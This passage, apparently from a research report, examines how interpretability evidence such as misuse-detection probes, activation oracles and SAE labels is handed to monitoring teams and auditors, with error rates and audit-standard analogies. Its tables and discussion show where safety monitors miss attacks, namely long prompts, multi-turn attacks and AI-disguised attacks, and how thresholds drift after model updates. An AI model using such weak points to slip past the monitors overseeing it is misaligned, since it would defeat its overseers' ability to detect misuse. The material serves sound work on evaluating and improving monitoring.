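In 2025 the Japanese company Rakuten began using probes to find personal information in messages to its AI agents so it could filter it out. Goodfire had built the probes from SAE features and trained them on artificial messages, without access to Rakuten's production data. The two companies were about as separate as a producer and recipient can be, and the probes still worked on real messages. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the same small model answered the question in words.

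F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alerts that are right and the share of true cases that the detector catches. It doesn't show whether a recipient should expect more false alarms or more missed cases. A score of 96% could mean catching 99% of the personal information with 93% of alerts correct, or the reverse. Rakuten cared far more about misses, so Goodfire compared its methods mainly by the share of true cases they caught. A smaller model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task did as well as the probes on one measure and better on another. This account comes from Goodfire, the vendor.

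Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) break the errors down much further in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. The rates below are for the research probes.

| Error | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
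|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that an AI model had disguised | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

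Someone who had tested the simple probe only on short prompts would have found that it missed about one attack in seven, and would have had no reason to suspect that it missed nearly all attacks in long prompts. Neither probe was trained on long prompts, but the simple one averages its score over the whole text, so a short harmful request barely changes the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless words. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring stretch instead.

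Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. Those weights reflect a judgement about how many ordinary users it is acceptable to obstruct to stop one attacker, and another company might reasonably disagree. Anthropic gave its classifiers a larger "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests so that it could be more confident of catching harmful ones. A recipient who uses a detector with its threshold already set is also accepting the producer's judgement about this trade-off.

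If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the selected probe's alerts would be correct, given its error rates on ordinary prompts and short attacks. A second check can raise that share. In one arrangement that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe decides the clear cases and a language model reads the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

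Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), similarly uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. In a trial on real traffic, in which the system scored exchanges without blocking any, it flagged 0.05% of them. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful or how many harmful ones the system missed.

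In the invented example, a second classifier that kept 95% of the correct alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones would leave about 86 correct and 50 false, so most of the alerts left for reviewers would be correct. But the benefit depends on the second classifier making different mistakes from the first, which the recipient would have to test.

Probes are improving quickly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., November 2026) reports a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the work of AI agents, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Both thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. If the probe flagged 5% of ordinary sessions, and 1 in 1,000 sessions were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. It would probably do much better than that, because Alfano and colleagues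 chose difficult harmless sessions, but a recipient can't calculate its own workload from such a test.

### An activation oracle's confidence

A probe at least outputs a number that a recipient can calibrate, whereas an activation oracle answers in sentences, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. They ran the secret-word test from Karvonen and colleagues with 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, which gave 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle and on how they obtained the answer.

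They compared five sources of confidence. In the table, AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column is the average gap between the confidence and the share of answers that were right. Both measures are given as ranges over the four oracles.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
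| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 |
| The probability it gives to the label "very high", out of five labels | 0.64–0.81 | 7–43 |
| The probability it gives to its answer | 0.67–0.91 | 4–26 |
| The share of twenty repeated answers that agree | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 |
| Its probabilities for the 20 possible words, when it has to choose one | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 |

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help an auditor tell right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample and was right 22% of the time. Another was, on average, more confident when it was wrong. An auditor who accepted only answers with a stated confidence above 90 would accept nearly all of them. In one pair of samples, an oracle gave 100% to both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue". When the researchers repeated the questions, the right answer came back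 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of chat models to express high confidence whether or not they are right. The oracle nearly always favors the label "very high", but how strongly it favors that label varies, and this variation helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

An auditor who can list the possible answers should make the oracle choose among them. When these choices were ranked by confidence, at least 90% of those in the top half were right for every oracle. An oracle that answers freely often says something generic like "secret" or "password", which takes probability away from the real word. Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and in a third to a half of those cases the oracle picked the right word when made to choose.

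An auditor without a list can ask the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree. The count depends on how much randomness the oracle uses, and five secret words with known answers are enough to tune that randomness. With more known answers, the auditor can rescale the probability of a single answer, which works about as well and needs one answer instead of twenty.

An auditor searching for a hidden objective usually has neither a list of possible answers nor solved examples. Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the question repeatedly in this case too, at a standard level of randomness. The auditor can then use the agreement among the answers to decide which to check first, without treating it as a probability. Making up a list of suspected objectives would be risky, because a forced choice always produces an answer from the list, even if the real objective isn't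 on it. The main experiments didn't have this problem because the right word was always on the list.

All the methods that work need more than the oracle's written answer. Repeating the question requires the oracle and the activations, and the others also require the oracle's internal probabilities. An auditor who receives only a page of answers therefore has no way to judge them, unless the producer runs one of these methods first and includes the results.

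### Invented details in NLA descriptions

An NLA's descriptions don't come with a confidence level either, and many of their claims are what researchers call confabulation, meaning fluent, specific statements that the input doesn't support. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each description into single claims and compare them with the text the target model had read. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims. For example, one text gave the real name behind a stage name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description of the activation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

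These rates overstate how often a description is wrong about the model. A correct guess about what the text will say next counts as unsupported, and a claim that contradicts the text might accurately describe a model that had misread the text. The judge was also an AI model and will have made mistakes. But a recipient who reads the descriptions as statements about the input will usually be misled about the details.

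The descriptions are still informative. Another model, shown only a description, picked the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. The recipient therefore can't just ignore them. It has to separate the mostly reliable gist from the mostly unreliable details, even though both are stated with the same confidence.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models by the standard method and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. The correlation during training was between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two things that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. But it means a good reconstruction score, the figure a producer is most likely to quote, is no evidence that the descriptions are true.

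Part of the explanation is that training can fail to reward true statements. The activations are scaled to length 1, and the best possible rebuilding error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Imagine that an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. "It points north or south" is true and rules out half the options. But north and south average to zero, as all four directions do, so the error stays at 2 and the statement earns nothing. Meanwhile, a false name that happens to move the rebuilt activation closer to the original does earn a reward.

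Lek and colleagues changed the training so that the second model also sees a noisy copy of the activation. The statement now earns a reward, because ruling out east and west helps the second model clean up the copy. With this version, called Flow-NLA, 61% to 73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% to 84% for their NLAs trained by the standard method. The descriptions were about as informative as before.

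A recipient with the original text can run the same check, but it works worst on the claims that make an NLA worth using. If a description states that the model suspects a test, and nothing in the conversation mentions one, the recipient can't tell from the text whether the NLA has found a hidden thought or made one up. A recipient who keeps only the claims that the text supports will be left with things it could have read there.

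### Readers who fill the gaps

A true explanation can mislead as well, if the reader takes it to answer a question that it doesn't address. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

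- how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score;
- the smallest set of changes that would have produced a different outcome;
- curves showing how the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

After each explanation, the participants answered four questions using only what it showed. No single explanation could answer all four. Participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when an answer was missing they rarely noticed, and inferred one from assumptions about how the explanation must work. For example, the steepness of a curve showed how much the score would move if a fact changed, not how much that fact contributed to the present score. All nine still used the curves to rank the facts by importance, and one reasoned that the fact with the steepest curve had affected the score most.

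Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky. An explanation leaves out how someone produced it, which is harmless until the reader needs that detail to know which conclusions the explanation doesn't support. Claude Opus made a similar mistake in the CHIVE experiments when it took an NLA's failure to mention a cause as evidence that there was none.

More explanations didn't reliably help. Participants next saw all three explanations on one screen. Together these contained every answer, but many participants kept using their favourite, and some took apparent agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read the first one correctly. A chatbot that responded to questions by fetching a suitable explanation did little better, because it never told people why their earlier inference was wrong.

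The researchers then tested a remedy on 316 people, each of whom saw either the contributions or the curves. One group got the explanation with a brief note on what it shows. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question couldn't be answered from the explanation and why. A third group's chatbot did the same, then supplied an explanation that did answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people chose it.

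| Help received | Contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and supplies a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Among people who saw the contributions, the chatbot also raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 68% to about 80%, so it did more than make people say "cannot tell" more often. But people with a chatbot spent roughly 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of the benefit may have come from extra time and practice. No group in the larger study received further explanations without a statement of limits, so the evidence that such explanations fail on their own comes from the nine interviews.

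Engineers and auditors know far more than these participants did, but their expertise may not protect them much. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Kaur and colleagues that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

The result casts doubt on the view that a good specification makes the handoff reliable, because the group that did worst also had a written note. A specification sheet contains more than that note did, including the actions that the evidence doesn't support, but the people who improved had heard about a limit just as they were about to overstep it. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit in advance, because readers would then have to work out which ones matter to them. More than three quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots couldn't be answered from the explanation they were looking at.

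A producer could build the same kind of help into a handoff. If someone on the editing team asked how far to turn up "medical emergency" to stop the lecturing, the reply would explain that the label comes from texts that activate the feature and can't be used to predict the effect of an edit. The reply would then show how little changed when the producer tried the edit.

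## How errors build up from one step to the next

A producer who answers the recipient's questions can prevent some misreadings, but by then the feature or its label may already be wrong. The recipient acts last, so a mistake at any earlier step can spoil the result.

### The arithmetic of four steps

Suppose the chatbot company handed over many features like "medical emergency" and later checked how often each step went right. In this invented example, the feature captured the concept in 90% of cases, the label was faithful to the feature in 80%, the recipient read the label correctly in 85%, and the action had the intended effect in 70%. Recording the activations rarely goes wrong, so the calculation leaves it out.

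If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all four steps hold is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.70 ≈ 0.43.

Without independence, it could be anywhere from 25% to 70%. The upper limit comes from the weakest step. All four can't hold more often than the action works, and they hold 70% of the time if every other error falls on a handoff where the action fails anyway. For the lower limit, take 100 handoffs and count the failures: 10 at the feature, 20 at the label, 15 at the reading and 30 at the action. If no two fall on the same handoff, they spoil 75 and leave 25. Any overlap leaves more. For steps with reliabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

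1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

A recipient who has only the four separate figures therefore can't tell whether the chain usually works. Multiplying the figures needs no assumption if each one counts only the cases in which all earlier steps went right, but measuring them that way requires someone to follow the same features through the whole chain.

### Which step to check first

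Correcting half the label errors raises that step to 90% and the product from 43% to 48%. Correcting half the feature errors raises the product only to 45%, and correcting half the action failures raises it to 52%, so halving the errors at the weakest step helps most. These figures again assume that errors at different steps are independent. If every handoff with a wrong label would have failed at the action step anyway, correcting the labels would not increase the number of successful handoffs.

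The best order for the checks also depends on how long each one takes. Suppose the recipient will drop the feature as soon as one check fails, and that checking the label against fresh texts takes two hours while a trial of the action takes ten. Starting with the label takes 2 + 0.80 × 10 = 10 hours on average, and starting with the action takes 10 + 0.70 × 2 = 11.4. The rule is to begin with the step that has the highest chance of failure per hour of checking. But a recipient with time for only one check should usually try the action, because that measures the result it wants. An auditor usually can't test its action, which is to write a finding, so it should start with the label.

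### Actions that work for the wrong reason

Independence is an odd assumption here because it means the action works as often after a wrong label as after a right one. If that were true, the explanation would be useless for choosing the action. In the example, 70 of 100 actions work, but an earlier step failed in 27 of those 70. An editing team that counted only its successful edits might greatly overestimate how accurate its labels are.

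If the explanations are useful, the action should work more often when the first three steps are correct. All three are correct 61% of the time if their errors are independent. If the action works in 90% of those cases, all four steps succeed 55% of the time. Seeing the action work then raises the probability that the first three steps were correct from 61% to 79%, which is useful evidence but not proof.

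Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose feature 20,417 responds to anyone who needs urgent help, including people trapped in lifts, so its label, "medical emergency", is too narrow. If the team wants to reach all these people and reads the label loosely, as "somebody needs help fast", its alerts will be right. But a new colleague who reads the label strictly will mistake alerts about people trapped in lifts for false alarms.

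### One score for two steps

When AI systems both write and grade SAE labels, a low grade can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature never had a coherent meaning. The producer should rewrite the label in the first case and retrain the SAE in the second, but one score doesn't show which has happened. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool that helps experts tell these failures apart. It sorts features into five categories:

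| Category | What the expert finds | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no sensible boundary | Feature |
| Noisy activation | The feature responds to texts with nothing in common | Feature |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | Label |
| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic, domain or tone | Label |
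| Well-explained | The label fits the texts | None |

Incoherent splitting is the hardest to notice. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Each had a faithful label and looked sound on its own. An expert who compared them found that the first covered every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary exception.

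Some splitting is harmless. For example, a large SAE may have separate features for algebra and geometry where a smaller one has a single feature for mathematics. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a worse kind, called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on certain cases because a more specific feature encodes the same information. In one SAE, a feature for words that start with S did not activate on "short" because a feature for that word encoded its first letter instead.

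The training penalty on feature strengths causes this. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions and every dictionary entry has length 1, rebuilding the activation for "short" from both entries takes a strength of 1 on each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower when "starts with S" stays off. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

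A feature for strokes could absorb "medical emergency" in the same way, so that feature 20,417 doesn't activate on "half of his face is drooping". A labeller who reads only the texts where feature 20,417 activates most strongly would never see this failure. Such misses would lower the catch rate on the specification sheet, but a reader couldn't tell from the rate what caused them.

### Sorting 16,384 features

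Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability experts to diagnose a public SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the experts could see twenty texts, along with labels from three language models and three automatic scores for each label. Each expert worked for about two hours and gave 85 to 106 features a final category by hand. Classifiers trained on these judgements sorted the remaining features.

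By these counts, 45% to 51% of features were well explained, depending on the expert. Most of the failures were noisy features. The feature step of the chain succeeded only about 55% of the time, far below the invented figure of 90%, and labels were faithful for 84% to 91% of the sound features. If this is typical, rewriting labels would not fix most of the failures.

The counts come almost entirely from the classifiers, though, which performed poorly. One of the researchers, helped by Claude Opus 4.8, made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. On macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, the experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference features were harder than average, so the classifiers may have done better on the others.

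Sorting by the automatic scores alone gave 0.36 and rated 58% of the noisy features as well explained. A recipient who kept only the labels with good scores would therefore have kept many labels for features with no particular meaning.

A low score can be just as misleading. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), an AI judge graded a model's descriptions of features by comparing them with existing labels. People then reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to the existing label, 11% to the judge, and only 27% to ordinary mistakes by the model. Another 18% concerned features that were active too rarely to describe well.

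### When agreement is misleading

SAE features have no official meanings to compare a label with, so Kim and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of reliability, both among the AI labellers and among the experts. Combining all three experts raised the score to 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's full results. But most of the increase came from replacing classifiers' guesses with judgements made by hand, which had a net gain of 158 correct answers over the three sessions, compared with 9 from majority voting.

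Agreement among AI labellers can also influence the person who checks their labels. One expert tended to look at the texts only after reading the phrases the labellers agreed on. The labellers had described one feature as "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the label, then accepted it after noticing phrases like "citation omitted". The pattern may be real, or the expert may have seen it because they knew what to look for. Kim and colleagues suspect the second explanation and recommend reading the texts first.

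The AI labellers may agree because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI judges that choose the better of two replies. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This measures how precisely the panel estimates an average, not how often its majority is right. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even greater loss.

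Using models from different companies may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models. But among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. Adding weaker models to the panel brought in more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the three strongest judges was still more accurate.

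Correlated errors could make a label check much less effective. If a labeller and a checker each misjudge 20% of features, and their errors are independent, 4% of labels are wrong and pass the check. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as with those three strong judges, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16, or about 13%. This is only an illustration, because judging labels may differ from judging replies.

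A shared cause of error can raise the chain's overall success rate. If messages in Tagalog cause errors in the feature, the label and the action, those errors fall on the same handoffs and more of the others go right, so the rate rises above 43%. A shared cause is dangerous when it affects both a step and the check on that step.

### Picking the most striking result

The 80% figure for labels is an average over all features, but recipients don't choose features at random. They choose the one with the best score or the most alarming name, and an unusually good score is partly due to luck.

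van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had language models label and grade about 250 features, then repeated this with new random samples of the texts that activate them. Average scores hardly changed. But on three of four measures, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. These choices of text, labeller and wording together affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did.

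It is possible to estimate how far a high score should fall on a second try. On one measure, which tests whether an AI can tell from the label which texts activate the feature, only about 18% of the variation between features persisted from sample to sample in the small model Pythia-160M. The average score was about 0.67. A feature that scores 0.90 should therefore be expected to score about

0.67 + 0.18 × (0.90 − 0.67) ≈ 0.71

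next time. Anyone who picks a feature for its score should measure it again on new texts, and the producer should report how many features it looked through. An auditor who reads hundreds of NLA descriptions and quotes the most specific one runs a similar risk, since the specific details are often invented.

### When the model changes

Even a chain that works can stop working after an update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, then changed the models and ran the same probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing, did little harm. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, and about one in seven fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar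 contrast, with losses of 0.08 to 0.10 on one model after fine-tuning.

Newly trained probes recovered nearly all the lost performance, which shows that the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also repaired the old probes by running the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model and learning a map from the new activations back to the old. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC.

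A monitoring team can face many more false alarms after a model update even when AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with another public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes counted as stale by Duan's criteria. Mapping the activations back didn't reliably restore the false-alarm rate, but resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored it in all nine comparisons of the first group and needed no new human labels.

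If the false-alarm rate for "medical emergency" rose from 0.5% to 7.5%, a million messages would produce about 75,000 false alarms, and only one alert in roughly 430 would be genuine. The sheet expires when anyone retrains the chatbot, but that helps only if somebody tells the monitoring team. The monthly check wouldn't detect the increase because it fails only when the catch rate drops below 80%, so it also needs a limit on false alarms.

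### Testing each link

A recipient could try to test the steps one by one. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a method with five stages:

1. **Probe design.** Write down what would count as success before collecting data.
2. **Feature extraction.** Find candidate features, with an SAE for example.
3. **Causal validation.** Alter each feature and see whether the output changes as predicted.
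4. **Robustness testing.** Repeat the tests with new wording, unfamiliar data and a fine-tuned model.
5. **Deployment integration.** Combine the result with other safeguards and measure false alarms and misses.

Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small, with the same name-completion task that Mahale used. For each of 16 names, an SAE had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer. Switching off such a feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7, from a typical lead of 3.7. With fifteen of these features off, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time. The features would therefore be useful for detecting the right name, but poor targets for someone trying to change the model's answer.

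When Munigety reworded the sentences in the fourth stage, the features were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of switching one off fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A producer who had tested only whether the features still responded would have missed this drop. None of the robustness tests involved a fine-tuned model, so they don't address the problem of updates.

Among the ten features tested, those that responded more exclusively to one name tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56). That would be another reason not to pick the most striking feature, but with only ten features the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.88 to slightly above zero.

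The last stage is the least convincing. Munigety estimates that a monitor built from these features would cut the cost of the model's mistakes from $1,000 to $8.96 per thousand queries, but acknowledges that the costs and the 2% error rate are assumptions. A bigger problem is that GPT-2 got almost every test sentence right, so there were hardly any mistakes to catch. Munigety appears to have measured how well the features recognise a name and used the result as the rate at which they catch errors.

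The method also has no separate recipient, because one person did everything. To test the reading step, someone who wasn't involved would have to predict, from the label alone, what the feature will do on new texts.

### Measuring the whole chain

AuditBench comes closest to measuring a handoff from end to end. Because of the tool-to-agent gap, accuracy at one step poorly predicted the final result. Sheshadri and colleagues report a success rate for the whole investigation but not for each step, and the benchmark ends when the agent reaches a conclusion, before anyone acts on it.

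Measurements of finished products, such as Rakuten's filter for personal information, include the action. They show that a particular chain worked, but a recipient can't use them to predict whether another chain will work. *DECODE* examines features and labels without a recipient who uses them, and Munigety tests features and actions without a separate reader.

To fill the gap, researchers would have to follow the same features through every step and record whether each feature was coherent, its label faithful, the reading correct and the action successful. A random sample of 200 features would be enough to estimate the overall figure to within about seven percentage points. Researchers could also measure how often actions succeed after a wrong label, which they can't work out from separate accuracy figures for each step.

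## How external auditors use evidence that others produced

An auditor with a deadline can't wait for researchers to measure the whole chain. Financial auditors are often in the same position. They give opinions on accounts full of property valuations, pension estimates and results from distant subsidiaries, most of which other people produced. Their profession has detailed rules about what to check before relying on such evidence and who is responsible if it is wrong.

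### The parties to an audit

Many countries base their auditing rules on the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for auditing things other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. Accountants call this kind of job an assurance engagement.

According to the accountancy body ICAEW, an assurance engagement typically involves three parties. The responsible party carries out an operation or provides information, and is accountable for what is examined. The users receive the service or information, and the practitioner examines it for their benefit. When the outside auditor checks the chatbot company's claim about recognising emergencies, the company is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the users include customers and regulators. The auditor therefore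 takes part in two handoffs, first receiving an explanation from the company and then giving an opinion to users who will never see the feature.

Before an auditor can check a result, somebody has to measure the subject against agreed criteria. An Indian standard on sustainability reports, reproduced by TaxGuru, calls this result the "subject matter information". Under ISAE 3000, the company can do the measuring and the auditor can check it, or the auditor can do the measuring. The producer of an explanation corresponds to the person who measures. The scheme by Tomsett and colleagues does not include this role.

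### Experts on either side

Suppose a company owes its workers pensions and hires an actuary to estimate the cost. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on evidence (ISA 500), the actuary is a "management's expert". The auditor has to do three things before relying on the estimate, in as much depth as its importance warrants:

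1. Evaluate the actuary's competence, capabilities and objectivity.
2. Understand the actuary's work.
3. Evaluate whether the work is appropriate evidence for the particular claim in the accounts.

The team that found feature 20,417 would also be a management's expert. Its members may be excellent at training SAEs but know little about medical emergencies, just as an actuary who specialises in property insurance may know little about pensions. Their capability depends partly on whether they had enough time and resources. The auditor can't ordinarily treat an expert employed by the company as more objective than its other employees. An outside contractor may be harder to intimidate, but could own shares in the company or sell it other services.

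Auditors need to understand the field to understand the work, and those who can't need their own expert. Even with a good specification sheet, auditors would therefore also need to know whether interpretability researchers generally accept the producer's methods and assumptions.

The third check guards against an easy mistake with labels, which is to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A share certificate is evidence that the shares exist, but not necessarily of who owns them or what they are worth. Similarly, the texts that activate the "medical emergency" feature are evidence about what it responds to, but not about whether it affects the chatbot's replies.

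The rules differ for information that the company didn't commission. If actuaries publish a mortality table for general use, the auditor considers whether it is relevant and reliable, and whether the company could have influenced it. If the same actuaries prepare figures for the company, they count as management's experts. By this logic, the SAE that Goodfire published for Llama would be an outside source, but an SAE that Goodfire trained for a company that commissioned it would be the work of a management's expert.

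ISA 500 also ranks evidence by reliability, with exceptions. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain by asking, so an auditor who runs the sheet's supplied code on new messages has better evidence than one who only reads the catch rate. Asking can reveal an error but ordinarily can't establish that there is none. The same caution would apply when an activation oracle answers "No" to an auditor's question about a hidden objective. More evidence doesn't necessarily make up for poor evidence, so having a hundred NLA descriptions isn't in itself a reason for confidence.

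A different standard, ISA 620, applies when an auditor hires its own expert. Under the edition from the UK regulator, the FRC, the auditor has sole responsibility for the audit opinion, and using an expert doesn't reduce that responsibility. The auditor has to check this expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity too, agree on the scope of the work, and evaluate the findings, methods and data. For audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, amendments by the IAASB (2026) align the standard with new ethics rules on outside experts.

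The evidence may also come from another auditor. A firm that audits a multinational often relies on local firms to examine subsidiaries, and the IAASB's standard ISA 600 covers this arrangement. The lead auditor has to direct and supervise the local auditors, review their work, and confirm that they are competent and independent. The lead auditor's report doesn't normally mention them.

| Source of the evidence | What the auditor has to check | Counterpart in an audit of the chatbot |
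|---|---|---|
| Expert working for the company (ISA 500) | Competence, capabilities and objectivity; methods, assumptions and data; relevance to the claim | The team that found "medical emergency" |
| Published source (ISA 500) | Relevance and reliability, including who can influence the source | An SAE that anyone can download |
| Expert working for the auditor (ISA 620) | Competence, capabilities and objectivity; whether the work is adequate for the audit | An interpretability researcher whom the auditor hires |
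| Another auditor (ISA 600) | Competence and independence; the quality of the work, through supervision and review | A firm that tests the chatbot in Tagalog |

Under the international standards, whoever signs the opinion is responsible for it in all four cases. American rules sometimes let a lead auditor name another firm and divide the responsibility with it. Accountants accept the division of work that the first view defends, but they don't let the recipient blame the producer for a wrong conclusion, which gives the recipient a strong reason to check the producer's work.

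### The audit risk model

How much checking an auditor needs to do depends partly on how much the company has already done. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. A common formula breaks it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before anyone checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss such an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it too.

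Suppose a pension estimate is so complicated that the inherent risk is 80%, and the company's checks miss half of all errors. The chance that an error reaches the auditor is then 40%. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%, so its tests have to catch seven errors out of eight. If the auditor is wrong to trust the company's checks and they actually catch nothing, the same tests leave an audit risk of 10%, twice what the auditor believes it to be.

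Someone who reads a clean opinion should put the chance of an error above 5%. Out of 100 such audits, 60 involve correct accounts, 35 end with the auditor finding an error and 5 end with the auditor missing one. A clean opinion rules out the 35, so the chance of an error is 5 in 65, or about 8%.

These numbers are invented, and auditors mostly describe the risks in words like "high" and "low". But the formula shows why the auditor's choice of test matters. Detection risk applies to errors that the company has already missed. An auditor who repeats the company's method on the company's data will probably miss them too. In the worst case, detection risk is 100% and audit risk stays at 40%. Rerunning a company's SAE to confirm the company's labels comes close to this worst case.

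### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The formula assumes that an auditor who finds an error will report it. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, shortly after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. It had used partnerships run by its own executives to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year.

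In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also advised on some of the partnerships, so it was auditing transactions it had helped arrange. In ISA 500's terms, the fees were a self-interest threat to its objectivity and the advice was a self-review threat.

Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to how Enron accounted for some of these deals. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from its work on Enron. People inside the firm already understood the evidence, so a better handoff would not have helped.

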